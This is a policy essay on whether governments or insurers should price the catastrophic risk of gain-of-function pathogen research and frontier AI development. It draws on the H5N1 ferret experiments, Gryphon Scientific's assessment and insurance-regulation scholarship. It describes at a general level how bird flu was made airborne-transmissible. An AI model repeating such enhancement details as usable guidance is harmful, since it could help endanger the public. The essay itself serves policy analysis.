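# Who should assess catastrophic risk from regulated research: the state or insurers?

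## Why anyone would put a price on the risk of research

Some scientific research carries a small chance of very large harm to people who have no part in it. The standard example is work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and a newer one is the development of the most capable AI systems. Governments mostly manage such research with safety rules, funding conditions and occasional bans. In 2016 three researchers in Oxford suggested putting a figure on the harm a project risks causing and charging the project for it. The figure could come from a body commissioned by the state or from insurers who must pay if things go wrong. The two would have different motives and powers, so the choice between them affects both the size of the charge and what happens after an accident.

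### The flu experiments and the funding pause

The idea of pricing the risk of research came out of a dispute over bird flu. The H5N1 strain occasionally infects people and often kills those it infects, but it does not spread efficiently between people. In 2012 two groups published experiments on how that might change, using ferrets, the best animal stand-in for humans in flu research. Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues (2012), in *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets*, introduced mutations into H5N1 and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel through the air. Imai, Watanabe and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission*, took a version of the surface protein H5N1 uses to attach to cells, with four mutations, and combined it with the rest of the 2009 pandemic H1N1 virus. The hybrid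 spread between ferrets in droplets. Neither group saw a ferret die after catching the virus through the air.

No one knew what either virus would do in people. Ron Fouchier, whose team in Rotterdam made the first one, called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (Selgelid 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*). Supporters of the work expected it to help health agencies spot dangerous strains in the wild and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a virus could escape from the laboratory or be used as a weapon, killing millions or even billions of people. Some critics also wanted such experiments done only at biosafety level 4, the highest grade of containment, whereas the Rotterdam team had worked at an enhanced level 3. Defenders replied that the extra precautions, which included vaccinating staff against H5N1, made the two equivalent in practice.

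Flu researchers voluntarily stopped the experiments from January 2012 to February 2013. After a series of mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in US government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding in October 2014 for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Such experiments are called gain-of-function research. Officials planned to have a new policy within a year, but funding resumed only under a 2017 framework, which required a health department panel to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments before they were funded (Reason, 2025).

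### What laboratory safety rules leave open

Laboratories already had safety rules, but these covered only how people handled a pathogen once somebody had decided to work with it. The rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, are typical. As NIH (2026) described them when proposing a revision, an institution must keep a biosafety committee, report significant accidents and illnesses within thirty days, and immediately report any actual or potential exposure in its level 3 and level 4 laboratories.

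For most laboratories, protecting staff is the right concern. Most infections caught in a laboratory go no further than the person who caught them, so rules that protect staff deal with the typical accident. But the typical accident is a poor guide to the total harm. If 999 of a thousand accidents each made one worker ill and the last started a pandemic, a regulator who studied only the first 999 would learn almost nothing about where most of the deaths come from.

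Containment rules also don't settle whether an experiment is worth its risk. The scientists who review grant proposals judge that first, though few of them have any training in risk assessment, and journal editors judge it later. In a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals, none reported ever having refused a paper on security grounds.

US policy has since moved towards prohibition. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. For "potential" cases, the researcher and the institution must write a risk-benefit assessment, which a federal review body examines to make sure that the work stays outside the ban. The policy neither charges for risk nor requires insurance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that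 the ASM, the microbiologists' professional society, immediately warned that the broad categories would hamper the country's response to future outbreaks. The objection has some force against any ban by category, because such a ban ignores how important an experiment is, and a more important experiment can justify more risk.

### A charge in place of a verdict

The alternative, pricing the risk, first appeared in a working paper, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), and then in a journal article, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). Economists define an externality as a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who do not make the decisions about it. The danger of a pandemic is an externality of flu research because the laboratory and its funder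 make the decisions while the rest of the world carries the risk. Since nobody budgets for that risk, a dangerous project can beat a safer one of nearly equal merit, and the public then in effect subsidises the dangerous project.

Under their proposal, an independent assessor estimates only the project's risk and converts that estimate into a sum of money. The funder adds the sum to the cost of the grant, and scientists then judge, as they always have, whether the likely benefits justify the cost.

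The calculation leaves out the benefits of research because they are harder to estimate than the risks. An accident that leads to a pandemic has to pass through a series of events that an analyst can list in advance: the virus gets out, someone passes it on, and the outbreak escapes control. Records of past laboratory accidents and models of how diseases spread allow a rough estimate of the probability of each step. Nobody can make such a list for the benefits, because people do research largely because they do not know what they will find. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague, yet the work may have helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which assessed gain-of-function research for the US government during the pause, quantified the risk of accidents but described the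 benefits only in words.

I̶t̶ 

is easy to make too much of this contrast. Farquhar and colleagues concede that some links in the chain resist testing, such as how well a laboratory-made virus would spread among humans, and that experts who attempt the sum disagree. They also place deliberate misuse (biosecurity, in the jargon, as opposed to the biosafety of accidents) somewhere between the two, harder to estimate than accidents and easier than benefits. Their defence is that a rough number in the open is better than a rough number in a reviewer's head, since other people can see it and dispute it. They add that insurers already sell cover against terrorism and cyberattack, which are hardly easy to model.

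### An example laboratory

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a worker catches the virus and leaves the building without anyone noticing. If that happens, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the worker infects other people before doctors detect the infection. If the worker does infect others, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the virus spreads worldwide. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a million chance each year that the laboratory starts a pandemic. Suppose also that the pandemic would kill 10 million people.

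Expected harm is the probability of each possible accident multiplied by its damage, summed over all accidents. The example has only one accident, so the sum is short:

1/1,000,000 × 10,000,000 deaths = 10 expected deaths a year

Deaths can be converted into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, then together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, the laboratory's expected harm is $100 million a year. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real laboratory. They also leave out a pandemic's other harms, such as illness and lost trade.

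Suppose the laboratory asks a grant panel for $3 million a year, and a second team proposes to study much the same question with a harmless virus for $4 million. Under today's accounting, the laboratory's project is cheaper. With the $100 million charge it costs $103 million, and the panel would need a very good reason to prefer it. The charge also gives the laboratory a reason to change its methods. If better containment halved the chance of an unnoticed infection, the charge would fall by $50 million, so an upgrade costing $20 million a year would pay for itself.

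The charge is only as reliable as the least certain estimate behind it. If the last probability in the chain is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the right charge is $1 billion. The panel also still has to compare risks with benefits when it decides whether the knowledge is worth $103 million. This is an improvement, though, because the comparison has moved to a committee that is used to weighing vague benefits against definite sums.

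Scientists might reasonably complain that the charge would leave them less money for research. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want governments to make up for it by raising research funding, arguing that governments already pay for epidemics. A related complaint is that research also benefits outsiders, so it is unfair to charge only for the harm. In separate notes on the idea, Cotton-Barratt agrees that research has these benefits but replies that they are why it receives public funding.

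### Two ways to get the number

The authors describe two ways to estimate the expected harm. Under insurance-based assessment, the law makes the laboratory liable for the damage it causes and requires it to buy insurance, and the insurer's premium serves as the estimate. Under state assessment, the government commissions a body to estimate the expected harm, and the laboratory pays a matching charge to a central authority. Cotton-Barratt argues for compulsory insurance alone in his own notes, but in their joint work the three authors set out the strengths and weaknesses of each route without choosing between them. In 2016 they wrote that they were not in the right position to decide.

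The insurance approach depends on liability law. In many cases a victim can claim damages only by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. That can be hard to prove against any one party when an accident has a complicated history. Strict liability removes this difficulty by making those who cause damage pay for it even if they were not at fault. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want legislatures to state clearly that strict liability applies to gain-of-function research.

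Liability alone would still give the example laboratory little reason to be careful. A pandemic it caused would do $100 trillion of damage (10 million deaths at $10 million each), but if the university that runs it owns $5 billion, that is the most the university can lose. A one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic each year therefore costs the university an expected $5,000 a year, although the expected damage is $100 million a year. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof because it can't pay the damages a court could award, and so isn't fully deterred by them. The proposal is therefore to require insurance by law as well.

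Insurance creates moral hazard, which means that a laboratory has less reason to take care when someone else bears the loss. Under the proposal, the laboratory would pay a substantial first part of any claim to counter this. Insurers also cannot cover every loss. They buy reinsurance, which is insurance against their own largest losses, but even the biggest reinsurer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a global pandemic. Any workable version of the scheme therefore needs a limit on what the insurer must pay, and the premium would not reflect expected harm above that limit.

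### Why frontier AI raises the same question

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expected their method to extend to other fields with small chances of enormous harm. They did not name AI, but it fits that description. A company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models currently available, decides how much to test a model and when to release it. If the model then helps someone make a pathogen, or causes some other disaster, most of the victims will be people who had no say in the decision. The damage could also far exceed what the company owns, so its financial reason to be careful, like the university's $5,000, would be much smaller than the harm it could cause.

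The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 warned that AI could help malicious actors to synthesise pathogens, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes. Yet the funding ban of July 2026 mostly exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, and applies only once a proposal includes plans to make the dangerous agent. The government has promised that a group of officials will monitor developments in the computational work.

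Some of the reasoning applies less well to AI. A company that spends its investors' money has no grant to which a funder could add the charge, so a legislature would have to impose the charge or the duty to insure directly. The contrast between risks and benefits is also weaker, because a flu laboratory can fail in fairly few ways and there are decades of accident records to learn from, whereas a general-purpose model has many possible uses and a short history. In many of the scenarios that people worry about, the harm comes through a user's actions rather than directly from the developer. These scenarios are closer to the deliberate misuse of a published flu paper than to a laboratory leak, and Farquhar and colleagues found misuse harder to price.

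## The case for assessment by insurers

The main argument for insurers is that they pay for their own mistakes. An official who underestimates a laboratory's risk tenfold will probably never find out, and earns the same salary either way. An insurer who makes that mistake charges a tenth of what the cover should cost. Insurers can also inspect a laboratory, set conditions for cover and refuse to insure it.

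### From the statute to the safer laboratory

The scheme begins with a law that makes the laboratory strictly liable, meaning liable for harm it causes even if nobody proves negligence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that the legislature could do this by classing gain-of-function experiments as an "inherently dangerous activity", a legal category that already carries strict liability. Courts in many common-law countries might do so anyway, but a laboratory would learn that only after an accident. Negligence can be hard to prove. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, in England. Farquhar and colleagues recount that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government, farmers and consumers bore the cost.

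The law also has to define which harms count. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might include damage to health and leave out lost tourism or terrorism. Cotton-Barratt's notes propose a simpler rule, that a laboratory is liable for the direct consequences of its work, such as the accidental or deliberate release of a virus it made.

Next, the law makes insurance compulsory. An invented laboratory that studies animal diseases illustrates what this adds to liability. Each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a virus that would do $2 billion of damage to farming, so its expected harm is $2 million a year. Its owner is judgment-proof because its assets of $200 million wouldn't cover the damage, so under liability alone it expects to lose only $200,000 a year. Better drains and filters would halve the chance of an escape for $500,000 a year. They would reduce the expected damage to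 the public by $1 million a year but the owner's expected loss by only $100,000, so the owner doesn't buy them.

If the owner has to insure the full $2 billion, the premium will be about $2 million a year plus the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer who can see that the new drains work will take about $1 million off the premium, so the owner now buys them. The owner pays the premium every year whether or not anything escapes, and so no longer gains from being unable to pay for a disaster.

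The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness of liability in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. The weakness also explains why the insurance has to be compulsory, since an owner with $200 million has no reason to insure against the other $1.8 billion, which it would never have to pay. Many universities self-insure, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that their financial planners never consider the risks of particular experiments. A compulsory policy at least makes someone assess those risks.

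The underwriter decides for the insurer whether to offer cover and at what price. The closest working model is in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only that industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium using an engineering score from the inspection, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price and cover AI risks, so he has an interest in the view he defends, though he finished the research before joining and the company did not fund it.) In a flu laboratory, an underwriter would look at containment, training and the experiments themselves. Cotton-Barratt thinks insurers might insist on biosafety level 4, or on "molecular biocontainment", which means altering a virus so that it grows poorly in human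 cells.

Researchers then have to include the premium in the project's budget, which gives them a reason to choose safer methods, just as a state charge would. Engineers also gain a market for safety equipment, because a device that lowers premiums saves money for every laboratory that pays them.

### Why an insurer might get the number right

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on claims, and one that overestimates it loses customers to competitors. Farquhar and colleagues rely on both pressures in their case for insurers. But the second pressure requires competition, and they admit that the market for insuring pathogen research would be small and that a good risk model might cost more than an insurer could earn from it. They suggest that governments could subsidise the models.

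Competition need not push prices too low, because experienced insurers add a margin in case they have underestimated the risk. Suppose five insurers estimate the yearly cost of covering the same laboratory at $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million, and the true figure is $3 million. If each charges its own estimate, the laboratory takes the $1 million offer and the winning insurer loses $2 million a year on average. Economists call this problem, in which the lowest bidder is the one who most underestimated the risk, the winner's curse. Insurers add a larger margin when they are less sure of the risk.

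Insurers presumably learned this habit from losses, but an underpriced policy against a one-in-a-thousand-year accident can look profitable for a whole career. Regulation makes up for some of the missing experience. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the coming year, so that it fails no more than about once in 200 years. An insurer therefore has to study rare disasters even if it has never suffered one. Few laboratories or AI companies face such a rule.

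Insurers may also know more than governments. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that in various areas private insurers are better than governments at collecting and using the information that safety standards depend on. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they add that government regulators have no information advantage on average and do not earn more for better results. The argument is most convincing for car crashes, where insurers see a constant stream of claims. No insurer has claims data on laboratory-made pandemics, so insurers have to model how such a disaster would unfold, as they do for hurricanes and epidemics, and a government agency could build the same kind of model. The insurer's remaining advantage is its financial stake in getting the answer right.

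Having that money at stake also makes insurers less open to political pressure. In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke, who supports compulsory insurance, expects private firms to be less likely to "play games with risk assessment" when large sums depend on it. Many experts in that field are also partisans, some opposed to any new restriction and others in favour of outright bans. Suppose a government dislikes some harmless line of research and lists it as dangerous. A state assessor under pressure could set a ruinous charge, but under compulsory insurance the researchers could look for an insurer who recognised that the work was safe and covered it cheaply. This protection is incomplete, because a legislature could still invent new kinds of damage for which researchers would be liable, but it is hard to see what would replace it under state assessment.

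The state would also have little continuing work. It would write the liability law, keep a list of the research that needs cover, check certificates and continue supervising insurers' finances. It would not need a permanent staff of pandemic modellers. Farquhar and colleagues think the approach might also work better across borders than a national agency would. Liability laws differ between countries, but leading journals could agree to demand proof of insurance before publishing certain kinds of paper, wherever the authors worked.

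Pielke also argues that if no one will insure an experiment at any price, policymakers should take that as a strong sign that it is too dangerous to do. Reinsurance executives in London told him that gain-of-function research was insurable, up to losses that would threaten the insurers themselves. But a refusal is harder to interpret than he allows. An insurer might turn away a fairly safe laboratory because there are too few customers to justify building a risk model, and outsiders could not tell this from a refusal based on danger.

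### What insurers can do besides charge

Trout, drawing on Ben-Shahar and Logue, gives several reasons why an insurer would want to reduce risk, even though risk is what makes people buy insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. Lower risk also allows lower premiums, which attract customers. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it, and a client who welcomes inspection is probably a careful one.

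The simplest tool is the deductible, which makes the client pay the first part of each loss. Insurers also monitor their clients. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that American drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer when monitored. An insurer can also require particular precautions as a condition of cover, refuse cover, or reject a claim if the client broke the terms. Underwriters told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones, so the animal-disease laboratory, with its $2 billion policy, could expect regular inspections.

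Some insurers have gone further and paid for safety research. Trout, Dattani and Kvist give two American examples in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study them and certify products. In 1959, almost a decade before the federal government acted, insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute later rated cars for crashworthiness and lobbied for airbags. The article credits this work with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but roads, medicine and traffic law also improved, so the size of its contribution is hard to determine. Dattani and Kvist founded the company that Trout works for.

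Research of this kind benefits everyone, including rival insurers who paid nothing towards it. Trout therefore finds that an insurer with most of the market tends to invest more in prevention. This is in tension with the argument about price, because the premium is more likely to reflect the risk accurately when several insurers compete.

All these tools work best under strict liability. An insurer covers what its client owes, which can differ from the harm the client does, and a lawyer can sometimes reduce what the client owes for less money than a filter would. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes kept investigators' findings from the hacked company itself to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Courts in negligence cases also usually compare a firm's conduct with normal practice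 in its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping normal practice poor. Neither tactic saves much under strict liability, because firms have to pay regardless of fault.

### The objection that insurance makes people careless

Critics of the scheme point to moral hazard, and the animal-disease laboratory shows how serious it could be. Suppose the insurer pays every claim in full and can't tell whether the laboratory has installed the better drains, so it charges the same premium either way. Then the drains save the owner nothing, whereas under liability alone they at least saved $100,000 a year. Compulsory insurance has therefore made the owner less careful.

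The usual remedy for moral hazard is a large deductible. If the owner pays the first $50 million of any claim, the drains save it an expected $25,000 a year, compared with $100,000 without insurance. Only a deductible of $200 million, everything the owner has, restores the full saving. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours a version of this for AI companies, in which insurance starts to pay only after the company has exhausted its own assets. That removes the moral hazard, but a serious accident then bankrupts the company despite its insurance. A deductible can also only restore the care that the laboratory would have taken without insurance. Any improvement on that has to come from an insurer who can recognise good precautions and reward them.

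Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue that insurance would not make reckless behaviour attractive, because a scientist involved in an accident that badly harmed the public would suffer so much in other ways. They offer no evidence for this, but it is plausible for recklessness, since few virologists want to be known for starting a pandemic. However, a scientist who believes that an accident won't happen won't be deterred by its consequences, and psychologists have found that people often treat very small probabilities as zero. The people who approve the budget for drains may also have moved to other jobs before anything goes wrong.

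Risk-based premiums can also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents they narrowly avoided. If an insurer raises the price after every reported near miss, laboratories will report fewer of them, and everyone loses the chance to learn from mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases. This would protect reporting but deprive insurers of some of the best evidence they could have about which laboratories are careless.

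### Trout's framework

Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard and asks when it reduces harm anyway. In his ideal case, a firm already takes the right amount of care because it expects to pay for any damage, so insurance can only weaken that care. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only if something else has already pushed care below the right level. Trout calls such pressures distortions, and being judgment-proof is one of them. Larger distortions leave more for an insurer to correct, but insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance creates.

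Suppose a company should spend $10 million a year on precautions, but competition has led it to spend only $4 million. Being insured leads it to cut another $1 million. If the insurer's conditions then require it to spend $4 million more, the total rises to $7 million and the public is safer than it was without the insurance. If the conditions add only $500,000, the total is $3.5 million and the public is less safe.

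Trout expects insurers to achieve the least where a firm's own customers are the victims, because those customers can go elsewhere, which already gives the firm a reason to protect them. He expects insurers to achieve the most where rare, severe accidents hurt outsiders. A laboratory-made pandemic fits that description well, although he applies his framework in detail only to frontier AI.

Trout finds several distortions there, the first of which is the race for market share. AI companies work hard to fix faults that customers notice, such as false answers, but preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. As evidence, Trout cites reports that companies have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority. An insurer that covers several rivals doesn't mind which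 of them wins, so it has no reason to excuse any of them from a precaution.

Each AI company has an incentive to let the others pay for safety, because it can copy much of their research and shares in the industry's reputation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and a comparable AI accident would probably hurt careful developers along with the careless one. Even if every company meant well, the chance that at least one would misjudge a dangerous release would rise with the number of companies deciding alone. A shared insurer could fund research for all its clients and hold them to one standard.

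Trout also thinks that young companies with confident founders tend to neglect rare disasters, and that the company racing hardest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. This is the winner's curse again, affecting developers instead of insurers. Finally, companies may expect the government to rescue them. Trout is less sure that insurance would help with this, and notes that a disaster might bring a crackdown instead of a bailout.

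To his own surprise, Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the main distortion. He asks whether a $20 billion claim, about the most that insurers could cover for one company, would bankrupt the leading developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily, while many start-ups could not. His figures date from 2025, and the start-ups' finances have changed quickly since, but the choice of $20 billion matters more. Trout cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and every developer is judgment-proof against a loss of that size. He has shown only that the largest companies are not judgment-proof for losses that insurance could cover.

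The framework identifies where insurers could help, but Trout does not try to measure how much. His critics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would help at all, arguing that they are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce the risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) are more hopeful in *AI Governance through Markets*, but they list some obstacles: underwriters cannot easily see how an AI system works, and many businesses build on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from many of them at once.

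Trout replies that testing a live AI system is far cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size and the scale of its deployment would make expansion more expensive. Such a premium could plausibly limit how much AI companies deploy, but it would do much less to make them deploy carefully, since a careful company and a careless one of the same size and scale of deployment would pay the same.

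The price of insurance may hardly affect how the largest developers behave. Trout asks his readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, and guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run them, would behave much as they do now. If so, a premium would probably not change their behaviour either, since he believes the leading companies could afford it. The insurer's influence would have to come from its conditions and its power to refuse cover. That power would be considerable if the law required a large amount of cover for a few named catastrophes, as Trout proposes, because a developer that no one would insure could not legally operate. The insurer would then be doing much the same job as a government licensing agency.

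## The case for assessment by the state

A government that wants a licensing agency can create one directly, without passing a liability law and waiting for insurers to enter the market. It can order an assessment of any research that worries it, charge for damage far too large to insure, and stop a project. However, its assessors, unlike insurers, don't lose money when they are wrong.

### From a list of scenarios to a bill

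In the procedure that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the government first identifies an area of research as potentially dangerous. It then commissions a body to list the ways the work could hurt people, including accidents and deliberate misuse. For each one, the body estimates the probability and the number of deaths, and it converts the total into money as in the example laboratory. The laboratory has to pay that sum before it can do the work.

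The flu laboratory in the first example had a one in a million chance each year of starting a pandemic by accident. Suppose an employee also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of stealing the virus and secretly infecting someone outside. Nobody is watching that person for symptoms, so the infection almost certainly spreads to others, and as before it then has a 1 in 100 chance of spreading worldwide. Theft therefore adds a second one in a million chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. This adds 10 expected deaths a year and doubles the charge from $100 million to $200 million.

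Assessing every project separately would be slow and expensive, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the body could set one charge for a whole category of similar experiments. A laboratory with excellent filters would then pay the same as one with poor filters, though discounts for precautions that an inspector can verify would restore some of the incentive to install better ones. One advantage over an insurer's premium is that a laboratory needn't pay more than others for reporting its own mistake, because the state could collect accident reports from every laboratory and adjust the charge for all of them.

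### What the state can do that an insurer can't

No working market exists for insuring this kind of research, but the state can still impose a charge that covers the whole of the expected harm. Pielke puts the capital of the entire reinsurance market in 2022 at $638 billion. A policy backed by all of that capital would cover less than 1% of the $100 trillion in damage done by the pandemic in the example. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premium for a one in a million chance of losing $638 billion is $638,000 a year. The state's charge for the same accident is $100 million. The state can charge the full amount because it isn't promising to pay out $100 trillion, but this also means the charge doesn't guarantee victims any compensation.

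Private assessors have the least evidence about misuse. The chance that somebody will steal a virus, or make one from a published method, depends on who wants to and who can, and much of the evidence about that is secret. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could help to set the charge for some categories of research. Those agencies would probably not brief several competing insurance companies. But outsiders can't check an estimate that rests on secret evidence, and one of the main reasons for putting a number on risk was to let other people see and dispute it.

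A state assessor also answers, at least indirectly, to voters, which matters because even a technically perfect risk assessment contains moral choices. At a 2014 symposium, summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff pointed out that there are several ways to count deaths. Counting each death equally gives a child and an 80-year-old the same weight, while counting lost years of life gives the child far more. An assessor could also give extra weight to risks that people did not accept voluntarily. Fischhoff thought policy makers should make these choices. An insurer has no reason to consider them, since it cares only about the damages a court would award.

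However, voters can't hold anyone to account for an assessment they never see. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the US health department reviews pathogen research. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department told other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects it supported and what their risks were, but did not tell the public. When GAO recommended publishing more, the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

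### Shavell's four conditions

The standard argument for regulation comes from Steven Shavell, whose analysis of judgment-proof firms also helps the case for compulsory insurance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) asks when a society should make people pay after an accident and when it should control their behaviour beforehand. Two of Shavell's four conditions usually favour liability. The people who run a risk often understand it better than an official does, and liability is cheaper to administer because courts act only when harm occurs. The other two favour regulation. Liability deters poorly if the responsible party could not pay for all the harm or would probably never be sued, perhaps because the harm appears years later or is hard to trace.

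Both conditions that favour regulation hold for pandemic research. The university in the first example could pay for only a tiny fraction of the damage from a pandemic. It might also escape any lawsuit, since the source of a pandemic can be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from.

Even the conditions that usually favour liability are weaker here. Shavell made an exception for risks that people do not come to understand by taking them. A virologist knows whether her colleagues wear their respirators properly, but her laboratory experience does not tell her how often an escaped virus would cause a pandemic. Somebody has to fund research on that question, and a laboratory that did so would be giving the results away to all the others. Requiring insurance also removes most of liability's administrative savings, because an underwriter must then assess every laboratory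 in advance, as an official would.

Shavell compared regulation with ordinary liability, so his argument is weaker against compulsory insurance. Such insurance makes the laboratory pay for harm it could not otherwise afford, but only up to the limit of the policy.

### What happened when a government asked for the number

During the funding pause, NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific to assess gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, wrote the framework that guided NIH in overseeing the assessment (NSABB, 2016). Gryphon's study is the best available test of whether a commissioned body could produce the estimate that a charge requires.

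Gryphon had eight months for the work, and its leader explained the method to the board in January 2016 (Casagrande 2016, in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). To estimate how a virus might escape, the team drew fault trees, which trace an escape back to the combinations of human error and equipment failure that could cause it. It then modelled the first few infections one person at a time, because an outbreak that starts with a single case often dies out by chance. Finally, it used epidemic models to estimate how many people a global outbreak would make ill or kill. Where the team was unsure of an input, it ran the calculation many times with different values.

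The team mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones. It concluded that a flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits it considered would be less dangerous overall than the 1918 virus. It also found that staff working with SARS at biosafety level 3 were only about 3% as likely to infect themselves as staff working with seasonal flu at level 2.

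A charge needs an absolute figure, which the method could not reliably provide. Gryphon knew of no infections in roughly 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, so it guessed that three had gone unnoticed. Using elaborate models, it estimated that about 2% of seasonal flu infections caught in a laboratory would start a local outbreak and that about 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so 0.4% of infections would lead to a pandemic. Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year, and 0.4% of that is one pandemic in about 1,700 years. Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years.

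Misuse was even harder to assess. Gryphon calculated that if someone covertly infected a member of the public with a stolen pathogen once every 50 to 200 years, the danger would equal that from accidents. It thought such thefts had happened often enough in the past for security to deserve as much attention as safety. It gave no probabilities for the misuse of published findings, but judged that little additional danger remained for influenza, because scientists had already published the methods, and that more remained for coronaviruses.

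Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, who wanted the most dangerous flu experiments banned, criticised the draft but used its figures to estimate expected deaths. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Klotz (2015) started from Gryphon's three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years and reduced that rate to 3% of its value, assuming that a laboratory working with transmissible bird flu would take the same precautions as one working with SARS. Multiplying by 0.4% gave a chance of about 1 in 5.6 million that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year. A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected would cause about 91 million deaths, so the expected harm is 16.4 deaths per laboratory per year.

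At the $10 million per death used earlier, the charge would be $164 million a year. But Klotz thought Gryphon's 0.4% was probably 50 times too low, because an infected researcher could start a pandemic directly. Correcting for that would raise the charge to $8.2 billion. He also noted that other scientists put the fatality rate of bird flu at a small fraction of 1%. If the fatality rate were 0.1% and Gryphon's 0.4% were right, the charge would fall to about $3.3 million. A funder might pay $3.3 million for a good experiment but would never pay $8.2 billion, so the assessment does not settle whether the experiment should go ahead.

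Klotz also complained that many figures in the chapter on accidents had no stated source and that the chapter left out recent accidents in government laboratories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues noted that Gryphon had not fully supported its absolute estimate, which they took as a sign that the capacity for such work might be hard to build.

Gryphon's own staff largely agreed. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that NIH had asked them for an absolute measure of risk, but missing data had forced them to provide a relative one. Human error was the largest part of the risk, yet they found only one source that had measured it in a biological workplace, a study of bites of veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took their other error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no standard system for recording laboratory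 accidents, and nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories it had.

They thought these gaps would be cheap to fill, and that $5 million a year for research and record-keeping would make a significant difference. This is probably the best answer to the claim that Gryphon's difficulties prove the state can't do the job. An insurer would have lacked the same data, and only the state can order every laboratory to report.

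In August 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed extending its biosafety rules from work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to all research with biohazards (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). Institutions would have to report any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4 on an NIH template. The proposal covers only institutions that NIH funds, but it would give a future assessor more incident data than Gryphon had.

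### Current rules for pathogens

American policy has moved away from estimating harm. An executive order in May 2025 directed the White House science office to strengthen oversight of dangerous gain-of-function research and to have funding for it suspended in the meantime. In July 2026 the U.S. Government replaced its 2024 oversight policy with the current funding ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of such work.

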